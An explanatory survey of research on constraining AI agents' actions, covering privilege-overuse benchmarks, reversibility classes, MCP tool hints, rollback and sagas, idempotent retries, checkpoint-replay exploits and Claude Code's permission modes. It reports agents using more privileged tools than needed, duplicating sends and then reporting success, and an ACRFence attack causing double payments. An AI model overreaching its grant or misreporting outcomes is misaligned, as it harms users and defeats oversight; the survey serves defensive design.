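The condition keeps the agent inside its grant but doesn't make it use the grant sparingly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use more privilege than they need, with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios offers an agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The ordinary tools sometimes return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. An agent fails if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

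Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool five times, but used one 13 times after trying one ordinary tool and 35 times after trying two.

*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, identifies two reasons why models overreach even without an attacker. When a request involves several items, they may use a tool that reaches everything instead of using a narrow tool repeatedly. For example, an assistant might export the whole supplier database because the report needs eight records. Models may also switch to a more powerful tool because the narrower one lacks an optional feature.

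One simple way to make an agent less likely to turn to a powerful tool too early is to tell it how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ToolPrivBench with a note on each tool giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B chose a powerful tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Notes in the same format about response time did not reduce this share for any model.

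Much of this improvement was only a delay in using a powerful tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without the notes, it switched to a powerful tool after one error from an ordinary tool. With the notes, it tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors, and then used the same powerful tool. When the researchers also told it to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level, it tried the first tool again and succeeded.

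With neither the notes nor the instruction, this model completed 18.8% of all scenarios without using a powerful tool. That share rose to 21.5% with the notes alone, 39.5% with the instruction alone and 51.1% with both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overreached, but without the notes or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios, because it usually stopped and reported the temporary errors.

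*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent a small baseline of authority and letting it borrow more temporarily, within limits set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent's planner sees how much of the budget each option would use. An issuer outside the model enforces the limits, since a compromised agent has no reason to save its budget.

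The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has, the multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

One forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that reaches outsiders or changes something. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the agent cannot get the third whatever its budget. Each permission counts until the task's session ends, even if the agent gives it back earlier.

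The proposal includes no experiments, and it is hard to apply to the supplier report. The records are confidential and may contain text that suppliers wrote, and the email goes to another firm. On a strict reading, the assistant could not finish the task in one session. The company would have to treat the approved records as trusted or have a separate process send the email, and either choice brings back some of the risk that the ceiling is meant to remove.

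### Alice's address and a copy for Bob

A grant usually leaves some details open, such as Alice's address. Looking up her address in the company directory stays within the grant, but copying in Bob because of an instruction in a supplier record would widen it. According to Zhou and Zhang, looking up the address needs only good evidence, while copying in Bob needs approval from someone with the authority to add a recipient.

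Restricting the form of an answer does not determine who is allowed to give it. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" from the wrong source could still release confidential data.

The wording of the first rule also affects whether a later change counts as widening the grant. If that rule allows mail to any contact at the partner firm, filling in Alice's address narrows it, and Progent would apply the change without asking. If the grant contains no mail rule until the assistant has found the address, adding one widens the grant, and the employee has to approve it. The broad rule avoids this prompt but lets the assistant write to anyone at the firm until it finds the address. For a confidential report, the extra prompt is probably worth it. If the employee supplies the address with the request, neither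 the broad rule nor the extra prompt is needed.

Users can also agree in advance to let an assistant follow someone else's instructions, within limits. An employee might tell the assistant to send a report to whichever contacts Alice names at her own firm. If Alice then names Bob, a colleague there, the assistant may send him the report, but finding Bob's name in a supplier record would not authorize it to do so. The employee has given Alice part of the decision, so the grant should record that she may choose the recipients and that they must work at her firm.

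## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone and who outside sees them

The assistant can make mistakes even when it takes only the actions its grant allows. It can fix a wrong price in the report by editing the file, but once it has emailed that price to Alice, the employee can only send her a correction. Software that treats these two mistakes alike will either interrupt the employee over trivial edits or let serious errors through, so researchers have tried to sort actions by how hard they are to undo.

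Database designers faced this problem long before agents existed. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorted the actions in a transaction into three kinds. A transaction is a group of changes that must either all take effect or all fail. Unprotected actions, such as operations on temporary files, need no undoing. The system can undo protected actions, such as ordinary changes to a database, and must do so if the transaction fails. Nobody can undo "real" actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or moving an airplane's wing surfaces.

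Committing a transaction is also a real action, because afterwards only another transaction can alter its effects. If a company has underpaid someone, it makes a second payment for the difference, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. Accountants have long corrected errors this way, noting the error and making a new entry but never altering the old one.

A database can cleanly cancel a failed transaction partly because it hides the effects from other transactions. An agent that sends email or posts on a website can't hide the effects this way, since people may read the message within seconds.

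### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tool calls into five Reversibility Classes.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading a record |
| R1 | Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Creating a database table, which the agent can drop later though a trace may remain |
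| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a folder |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Sending confidential data to another firm |

An action belongs in R1 only if the software has saved the earlier state in full, the agent already has the right to restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. For example, a price change meets the first condition if an audit log records the old price, but it may not meet the other two.

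The class therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. A company can lower a private file edit to R1 by having its software save a copy first, but the edit keeps its original class if the save fails. Saving a copy does not lower the class of a disclosure.

A call's class also depends on its arguments. Each tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and narrower rules can lower the class for particular arguments. Waghmare and Sufi warn against writing such rules carelessly. A database query that begins with SELECT, for example, looks like a read but may call a function that changes data. A call that no record or rule covers counts as R4.

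For the supplier report, reading the records is R0 and creating the report file can be R1. Letting the reviewing agent open the draft is R3 because it changes access rights, even if the employee could withdraw the access with one click. The email to Alice is R4, although sending it is the purpose of the task. Waghmare and Sufi let a person explicitly authorise an R4 action, so the label doesn't mean that the assistant can never send the email.

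The classes also don't measure harm. An agent that cancels the wrong hotel booking may be able to make another, but the traveller could still be left without a room for the night.

### Undoing an action and being seen

R4 covers two different kinds of loss. One is the destruction of data, as when an agent empties the bin on a computer with no backup. No outsider knows about it, and a backup would have prevented the loss. The other is disclosure, as when an agent emails a price list to the wrong firm. Nothing is destroyed, but the firm now has the prices, and a backup wouldn't have helped.

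It is clearer to ask separately whether the agent can restore the earlier state and whether the action is externally visible. An action is externally visible if someone outside the user's environment sees, receives or acts on its effect. Sorted this way, eight everyday actions fill all four cells of a grid. Pushing code, which appears twice, means uploading it to a shared store called a repository.

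| | Nobody outside sees it or acts on it | Someone outside sees it or acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can put the earlier state back** | Editing a private file with a saved copy; saving a draft; pushing code to a private repository | Posting publicly and then deleting the post; giving an outsider access to a file and withdrawing it after they have read it; pushing code to a public repository |
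| **The agent cannot put it back** | Emptying the bin without a backup | Sending an email; paying a supplier |

A saved copy can make an action reversible, but nothing the agent does afterwards can undo what outsiders have seen. If an agent pushes a file containing a password to a private repository, it can remove the file with little harm done. If the repository is public, a stranger may have copied the password before the agent removes the file. Protection against disclosure therefore has to come before the action, for example by having the assistant save an email as a draft for an employee to send.

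Some positions on the grid depend on facts the agent may not have. Withdrawing access to the shared file restores everything if the outsider never opened it, but the agent needs a reliable access log to know that. The company also has to decide who counts as an outsider. A private repository may be open to contractors, and a file the assistant edits may send a notification to everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi ignore these incidental notifications and class the edit by whether the agent can restore the file. They acknowledge that someone who counts the notifications could reasonably choose a higher class.

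*From Interaction to Impact* (2024), an earlier taxonomy of actions on phone screens, lists "Impact on Other Users" as a category separate from reversibility, partly because people can't unsee sensitive information after someone shares it with them.

### Whether a correction is enough

Taxonomies disagree most clearly about email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and a settled payment irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) similarly treats a mistaken notification as something a cancellation message can compensate for. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, classifies a sent email as irreversible.

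The taxonomies disagree because they have different purposes. Zhai and colleagues want to know how an agent can adapt when a user changes the request halfway through, so they call an action compensable if a further step can produce a state that is acceptable under the new request. Metere wants to know when software should stop and ask a person, and counts an action as reversible only if the software can restore the earlier state on its own from a recent snapshot.

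Either answer can be right, depending on the email. A correction is enough if the assistant gives Alice the wrong meeting time, but if it sends her another supplier's confidential prices, she still has them after the correction. Waghmare and Sufi avoid the problem by putting every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, which is safe but treats the meeting time as seriously as the prices.

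Metere sorts actions into only two classes, reversible and irreversible, based on how the software carries them out. A file edit counts as reversible if it goes through a buffer that can cancel it, and as irreversible if it is made directly on the disk. This avoids having to inspect the disk, and developers can make more actions reversible by routing them through the buffer.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, come closest to keeping the two questions apart. Their five tiers include one for actions that irreversibly use something up and another for actions with an external side effect. But both tiers get a reversibility score of zero, and a sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step:

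score of the sequence = min(score of each step)

The log can therefore record that an external effect caused the low score, but a rule based only on the score treats an email and an erased file the same way. The score also can't represent an action that the agent can undo but others have seen, such as publishing a post that it later deletes.

### What MCP's hints leave out

The software that runs an agent often has to rely on what a tool's developer has declared about it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools that other software offers. The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lets a server, the program that offers the tools, attach four hints to each tool.

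| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes, not only additions | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside entities | True |

The default values are cautious, so a tool without hints counts as one that may destroy things and reach outsiders. None of the hints tells the software whether the agent can undo a call, though. A tool that moves files to the bin and one that erases them permanently may both carry the destructive hint. A server could truthfully mark an email tool as non-destructive, because sending a message only adds something. The idempotent hint helps with retries, but deleting a file is idempotent in this sense and the file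 is still gone. (Zhai and colleagues use the same word for actions that don't change the world at all.)

The open-world hint comes closest to marking whether outsiders can see an action, but it covers both web searches, which mainly bring text in, and emails, which send text out. Its meaning also depends on the setting, since "external" may mean outside the company's network or just outside the local machine (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

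A server can also mark a tool as read-only when the tool actually deletes files, so the specification says that clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, should never base decisions about tools on hints from untrusted servers. Even honest developers often leave the hints out. Five proposals for new hints or related features were open in March, but the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no changes to the existing four. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether the four hints are adequate and whether a hint should be able to change between calls.

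### How far the labels can be agreed

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry that classifies 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They then translated the tools' hints into the same classes to see how often the results matched the registry. Read-only tools became R0, and any other open-world tools became R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the rest became R1. Separately, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them.

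| Class in the registry | Tools | Hints gave the same class | Reviewer gave the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| All | 536 | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

The hints and the registry differed on 118 of the 481 tools for which both were available. The hints gave a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Most of the agreement came from tools that only read. On the other 178 tools, the hints matched the registry less than half the time, and they could never produce R2 because no hint describes compensation. The hints put ten of the registry's R4 tools in R0 because their servers had marked them read-only, and an agent that relied on those hints might run them without asking anyone.

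These differences don't show which label is correct. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance and still describe its entries as drafts. In their recovery experiments, they also found an exception to one R1 label, for saving a version of code during an unfinished merge.

The review is weak evidence that people agree on the classes, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. The overall match of 50.7% understates the reviewer's agreement with the registry as a whole, because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. If the match rates in the table held across the whole registry, the reviewer would agree with it on about 74% of the tools.

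The disagreements are concentrated in the middle classes. Of the 31 R1 tools, the reviewer kept only one in that class and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. This matters because Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent make R1 changes first and tell the user afterwards. They trace the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders see the change and who can reverse it. Some were errors, as when the AI recommended R0 for a browser search tool because it overlooked an option that writes the output to a file.

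People seem to agree much more on simpler questions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had three people independently label 120 MCP tools, including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. They recorded what each tool does (such as read, delete, send or spend) and its externality, meaning whether it affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. Their agreement was 0.88 on the type of action and 0.89 on externality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

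The labellers saw only each tool's name, description and list of inputs, so they were agreeing about its documented behaviour, which may differ from what it actually does. Yan did not ask them whether anyone could undo the action. The contrast with the Reversibility Classes is therefore suggestive at best, but it makes sense, because a description usually shows that a tool deletes files or sends messages but can't show whether the company keeps backups or whether the agent has the right to restore them.

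Software will often have to do this labelling, because agents can discover new tools as they work. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human labels for the main type of action on 90.0% of 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine its instructions, and for externality on 86.9%. Yan also ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools. Its action labels changed between runs for five of the tools, and its externality labels also changed for five, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time. In a simulation where the user banned one category of action at a time, using the model's labels let through 14% of the banned tools and mistakenly blocked 4% of the others.

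It would help to record the facts behind a reversibility label along with the label. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that each record include the affected state, the saved information, the agent's authority, the recovery action and the conditions under which that action works. For the report file, the record could list the saved copy, the assistant's permission to overwrite the file and the fact that nobody outside the company can open it. If someone later shares the file with Alice, the last entry is no longer true, and the software can raise the file's class before the assistant edits it again.

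## Saved copies, compensating actions and safe retries

An agent can restore a file only if some program has kept the old version, so the same action may be reversible on one machine and permanent on another. Whether closing a browser tab loses work also depends on the setup. Waghmare and Sufi entered drafts into test pages, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore command. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari returned an empty box. All three browsers lost the draft in a rich-text editor that had not saved it. When the page saved every edit to the browser's local storage, all three recovered the full draft.

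Few researchers build recovery into their agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions and other information between sessions. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues call these counts scoping estimates, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so the shortage is probably real.

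### Saving the old state

The simplest protection is to copy a file before the agent changes it. The software that carries out the tool call makes the copy and confirms that it exists before allowing the change. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) assigns this job to Chronicle, a component that runs in a separate process the agent can't modify. The copies need similar protection, or one mistake can destroy both the original and the backup, as happened at PocketOS.

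Restoring a saved copy gets harder once somebody else has edited the file. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The first puts back the whole saved copy, or snapshot. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, uses the saved copy to work out what the agent changed and removes only that. They tried each method on four text files in four situations, for 48 observations in all.

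| Situation | Whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited since | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague has edited another paragraph | Destroys the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague has edited the same line | Destroys the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
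| The software could not save a copy | The agent's edit does not go ahead | The agent's edit does not go ahead | The agent's edit does not go ahead |

All four files gave the same result in every cell. The edits came one after another, so the test doesn't cover a colleague saving the file during the restoration.

The merge did best, but it works on text, not meaning. If the assistant puts a wrong price in the supplier report and the employee then quotes that price in a summary at the top, a merge would correct the price in the table but leave the wrong one in the summary.

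Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems with Git, a program that tracks versions of code. The soft reset command cleanly undid an ordinary commit (a saved version). During an unfinished merge, it restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, stepping back by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

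In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a table that the agent had just created usually returned the database to its earlier state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind, which few users would mind. Deleting the table was more harmful if somebody had added a row to it in the meantime, because that row was destroyed. The database still returned to exactly its original state, so a test that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

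A check for newer changes prevented the loss of both the later commit and the later row by blocking the entire undo. The agent's mistake then stays until a person corrects it, which is usually better than losing a colleague's work without anyone noticing.

### Working on a copy and delaying messages

An agent can also work on a copy of a folder or database and leave the original untouched until someone accepts the result. The user can undo everything by deleting the copy. Metere's buffer for file edits works this way, and DeltaBox, a system listed in *Safe to Resume?* (2026), can quickly roll back files and running processes.

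Working on a copy protects the original only until the software commits the changes to it. In one of the SQLite tests, the tool committed each update before returning its result, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. If colleagues changed the original while the agent was working on the copy, the software also has to merge the two versions.

Restoring a backup cannot undo a disclosure, so an outgoing message needs protection before it goes out. The mail software can hold it for a set time, say ten minutes, during which the employee can cancel it. The delay only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. An employee who rereads the supplier report after pressing "send" might catch a wrong price, but nobody will catch it if the assistant sends the report overnight and the delay ends before morning.

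Zhou and Zhang warn that the contact or the approval may change while a message waits, so the mail software should check Alice's address and the reviewing agent's sign-off again when it releases the email.

### Sagas

Some tasks can't stay on a private copy until the end, because each step involves a different outside service. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a way to handle long database transactions that would otherwise block other users for hours. They split a long transaction into shorter ones, T1 to Tn, that take effect immediately. Each step that might later need undoing has a compensating transaction, so C1 offsets T1. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step succeeds,

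T1, T2, …, Tn

or the system compensates for the steps that did succeed, in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

where 0 ≤ j < n.

Suppose an agent has to book a flight (T1), a hotel (T2) and a car (T3), and the car booking fails. The saga then runs as follows:

1. T1 books the flight, and the system logs the booking reference and the command that would cancel it.
2. T2 books the hotel, and the system logs the same details.
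3. T3 fails before it takes effect, so there is no car to cancel.
4. The system finds T2 in the log as the last completed step and runs C2, which cancels the hotel.
5. It runs C1, which cancels the flight.

The full sequence is T1, T2, C2, C1. If the computer crashes between the two cancellations, the log shows that the flight still needs cancelling.

A compensating step undoes a change by adjusting the current data, not by writing back the old data. If T1 raises the number of reserved seats from 80 to 81 and other customers then reserve five more, C1 has to subtract one from 86. Writing back 80 would erase the other reservations, which is the same problem the snapshots caused.

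Other people can see and act on the results of a saga before it finishes. Compensation can also fail, for instance because of a bug that would recur on a retry. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having an alternative version of the code ready or asking a person to step in. They accept that some actions, such as firing a missile, may have no compensation. If a letter has already been sent, they suggest sending a second one that explains the problem.

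It helps to put any step that can't be compensated for at the end, so that no later failure can require undoing it. The supplier report already follows this order, with the email to Alice last.

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents with limited rights, treats any compensating action as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. If a grant lets an agent book hotels but not cancel them, the agent can't complete the saga above without asking for more access.

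### Sagas for agents

Programmers can write the compensating steps in advance when they know the workflow, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs each operation with a compensating one and records which operations depend on which. If a flight booking fails, the system can then find the hotel and train bookings that relied on it. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS, a system of agents that repair cloud services, similarly uses a safety property called transactional no-regression as its rollback mechanism.

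*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves recovery from the agent to separate software, which logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally runs compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. It gets these actions from the developer's settings or the tool's MCP description, and asks a language model if neither lists one.

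If RAC still finds no compensating action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it seems dangerous because some tools without a compensating action do permanent damage. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating an unknown tool as irreversible is safer.

One test by Perera and colleagues asks an agent to book flights for three people and makes the third booking fail, so the agent should cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, though the researchers had to modify SagaLLM's published code to get it working. An ordinary agent failed every time, even with instructions and examples for recovering from errors. When they repeated the test with GPT-5.4, none of the systems succeeded in any of three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and newer models may do better, but these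 results give little reason to rely on agents to undo their own actions after a failure.

Undoing an agent's actions is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that if the agents' steps are interleaved, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

### Retrying when the outcome is unknown

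The car booking above clearly failed, but an agent often can't tell whether an action has failed. If the assistant sends the report to Alice and the mail service doesn't answer in time, the request may never have run, it may have succeeded but the reply was lost, or it may still be on its way. Sending the email again is right in the first case but gives Alice two copies in the others.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services, including mail, billing and software deployment, over 25,930 runs. When the first request had succeeded but the reply was missing, the leading models checked before retrying and produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, their checks found no sign of it, so they retried and produced duplicates in 56% of runs.

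Better checking can't fully solve this. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time T of the timeout if the original request never ran, which means it must resend by then. Suppose also that new messages take time λ to appear in the "sent" folder. If the original request in fact takes effect after a delay δ, the agent will create a duplicate whenever

δ > T + λ

Before resending a request, the agent cannot tell whether the original is late or lost. Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and few do.

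The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the agent attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result without repeating the action. When Li made every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. The agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so they probably would not have told the user about the duplicate.

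An agent that rewords its request can defeat the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

An exact repeat within the same time period gets the same key. But if the assistant changes "Dear Alice" to "Hello Alice", the key changes too, and the mail service treats the email as new. It is safer for software outside the model to store the first request with its key and resend both unchanged. Li found that when a guard attached the keys automatically and the services accepted them, the share of tasks completed without duplicates rose to 99%.

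A model left to choose the key can fail to reuse the right one even when shown it. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed models the original key and an invalid extra one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

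Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if the service guarantees that repeating a request with the same key won't have a second effect, or if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. An empty "sent" folder doesn't establish either condition. If the mail service doesn't accept keys, the assistant should tell the employee that it doesn't know whether the report has gone out.

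### Returning an agent to a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so an agent can return to an earlier point after a crash or to try a different approach. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's state but not the outside world, so the agent may repeat actions it no longer has a record of taking.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a recipient could exploit checkpoint restoration to be paid twice. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob, and the agent makes the transfer with a unique reference. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, whose malformed response crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent generates a new reference and pays again, and the bank treats both transfers as legitimate. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten runs with a restoration produced a duplicate payment,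 compared with none of the ten runs without one.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In one example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when the service kept a list of used approvals. For the supplier report, the mail service should record that the assistant has used its permission to send one message. If that record exists only in the assistant's state, restoring a checkpoint erases it.

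Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restoration, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the software returns the recorded result instead of running the call again. If it differs, for example by naming another recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They had not yet built this system when they published the paper, and the model making the comparison could be wrong or be tricked. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since turned the requirements into a formal, machine-checked contract, tested five frameworks against it and provided a fix for the software that saves and loads the checkpoints.

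## Setting the levels: which actions to allow, ask about or refuse

The grant for the supplier report covers both reading a record and emailing Alice, so software that can only answer "yes" or "no" has to treat the two alike. A graded scheme gives it more choices, which run from the most permissive to the strictest:

allow < allow and log < hold < ask < refuse

"Allow and log" means the action runs and the software tells the user afterwards. "Hold" means the software prepares the action but delays its effect until a condition is met, such as a colleague's sign-off or the end of a cancellation period. "Ask" means a person has to approve the action before it runs.

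### Combining the inputs

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy based only on their Reversibility Classes. The agent takes R0 actions freely, notifies the user after R1 actions, and asks before R2 actions unless the cost fits a budget the user has already approved. It asks before every R3 action and never takes an R4 action on its own authority. A fuller rule also needs to depend on where the data is going, how sensitive it is, how much harm a mistake could do and how much the agent has already done.

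| What the software checks | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Grant | Not covered: refuse |
| Recovery | R0: allow. R1: allow and log. R2: allow and log within the budget, otherwise ask. R3 or R4: ask |
| Destination | Inside the company: allow. Outside: ask. On a list of blocked destinations: refuse |
| Sensitivity | Confidential data leaving the company: ask. Passwords or keys leaving the company: refuse |
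| Size of harm | Above a limit the company sets, such as interrupting a service that other people use: ask |
| Amount used | Limit reached: refuse |
| Order of steps | A required earlier step is unfinished: hold |

The company can set the limits differently, but the procedure for combining the rows stays the same:

1. If the software has no record of the tool, refuse the call.
2. Otherwise, find the outcome for each row. A row that doesn't apply counts as "allow".
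3. If the user has already approved exactly what a row would ask about, change that row's "ask" to "allow and log".
4. Apply the strictest outcome that remains.

Taking the strictest outcome prevents several harmless answers from outweighing one serious one, as they could in an average. It also means that a new row can only make the software more cautious, so an administrator can add one without rereading the others. The disadvantage is that an administrator can't make an exception by adding a row. A company that refuses all mail to a competitor's domain has to rewrite that rule before the assistant can write to one person there.

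Without the third step, the employee would have to confirm an email they had just asked for. But the approval has to be specific, because an employee who names Alice as the recipient hasn't approved everything the assistant might attach.

The procedure also depends on the labels. Waghmare and Sufi compared two sources of labels, their own registry and the hints that tools declare through MCP, under a rule that software asks about everything from R2 upwards. The two sources led to different decisions for 61 of 481 tools. Using the hints instead of the registry would have removed the prompt for 20 tools and added one for 41.

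### Six actions from the supplier report

| Action | What decides it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read an approved supplier record | R0 | Allow |
| Correct a price in the report file, after saving a copy | R1 | Allow and log |
| Let the reviewing agent read the draft | R3, but the employee asked for the review | Allow and log |
| Email the report to Alice before the review | The employee approved the email, but the sign-off is missing | Hold |
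| Email Alice a reviewed report that contains suppliers' bank details | Confidential data the employee never agreed to send | Ask |
| Upload the records to a newly discovered analysis service | No record of the tool, and no mention of it in the grant | Refuse |

When the sign-off for the fourth action arrives, the software applies the procedure again and sends the email if nothing else has changed. If the assistant then tries to send Alice a second copy, the software refuses because the limit is one message.

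The fifth action is the hardest, because the software has to recognise the bank details before it can ask about them.

### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code has six permission modes, which differ mainly in how they handle actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. The table follows the list in Soldani's handbook *Claude Code COMPLETE* (2026), which was checked against the version current on 12 November.

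| Mode | What happens to actions that would otherwise need an answer |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user decides |
| Accept Edits | File edits and seven common file commands run inside the working folder, and the user decides the rest |
| Plan | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | A classifier, which is a second model, decides |
| Don't Ask | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass Permissions | Almost all of them run |

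Accept Edits puts location ahead of recoverability, because one of the seven commands is `rm`, which deletes files permanently.

Claude Code used to start in manual mode by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for individual and Team plans from 14 August. In current versions, most interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode.

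In every mode, users can add their own rules to allow, ask about or deny particular commands. According to Soldani, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules and then the allow rules, and follows the first one that matches, so the strictest matching rule takes effect. If a user denies every command for Amazon's cloud but allows one that only lists files there, Claude Code still blocks the listing.

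In auto mode, two tiers of actions can run without review when none of the user's rules settles them: reading, and editing files in the working folder. Anthropic justifies the second by saying that users can review such edits through version control. There are exceptions for files that could affect what runs later or what the agent may do, such as the scripts that run when a command line opens and Claude Code's own settings.

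An assistant may be allowed to read files well outside the project without asking each time. The first time Claude Code's file tools try to read outside the working folder, the user gets a prompt, and one of the possible answers permits all such reads from then on. The assistant could then open any file in the employee's account. A scheme based on whether actions can be undone would allow this because reading changes nothing, but the assistant could later leak what it has read.

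Most other actions go to the classifier, which relies on a declared trust boundary. Anthropic's default boundary includes the working folder and the remote repositories configured for it when the session began. Everything else is external until the user or an administrator lists it. A remote repository that the agent adds during the session stays outside, so the agent can't extend the boundary by itself.

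Under the classifier's instructions, whether data can be sent depends on both where it is going and how sensitive it is. For example, uploading code to the team's private repository is normally fine, but uploading it to a public one may be a leak. The default rules also block outgoing messages that contain sensitive details the user did not authorise for that recipient, such as an email to Alice with suppliers' bank details.

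A user can lift many of these blocks by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, permission to force-push, which can overwrite a shared repository's history, must also name the branch. Each approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", but the classifier has to find them in the transcript at each check. A limit is lost if Claude Code drops it while shortening a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

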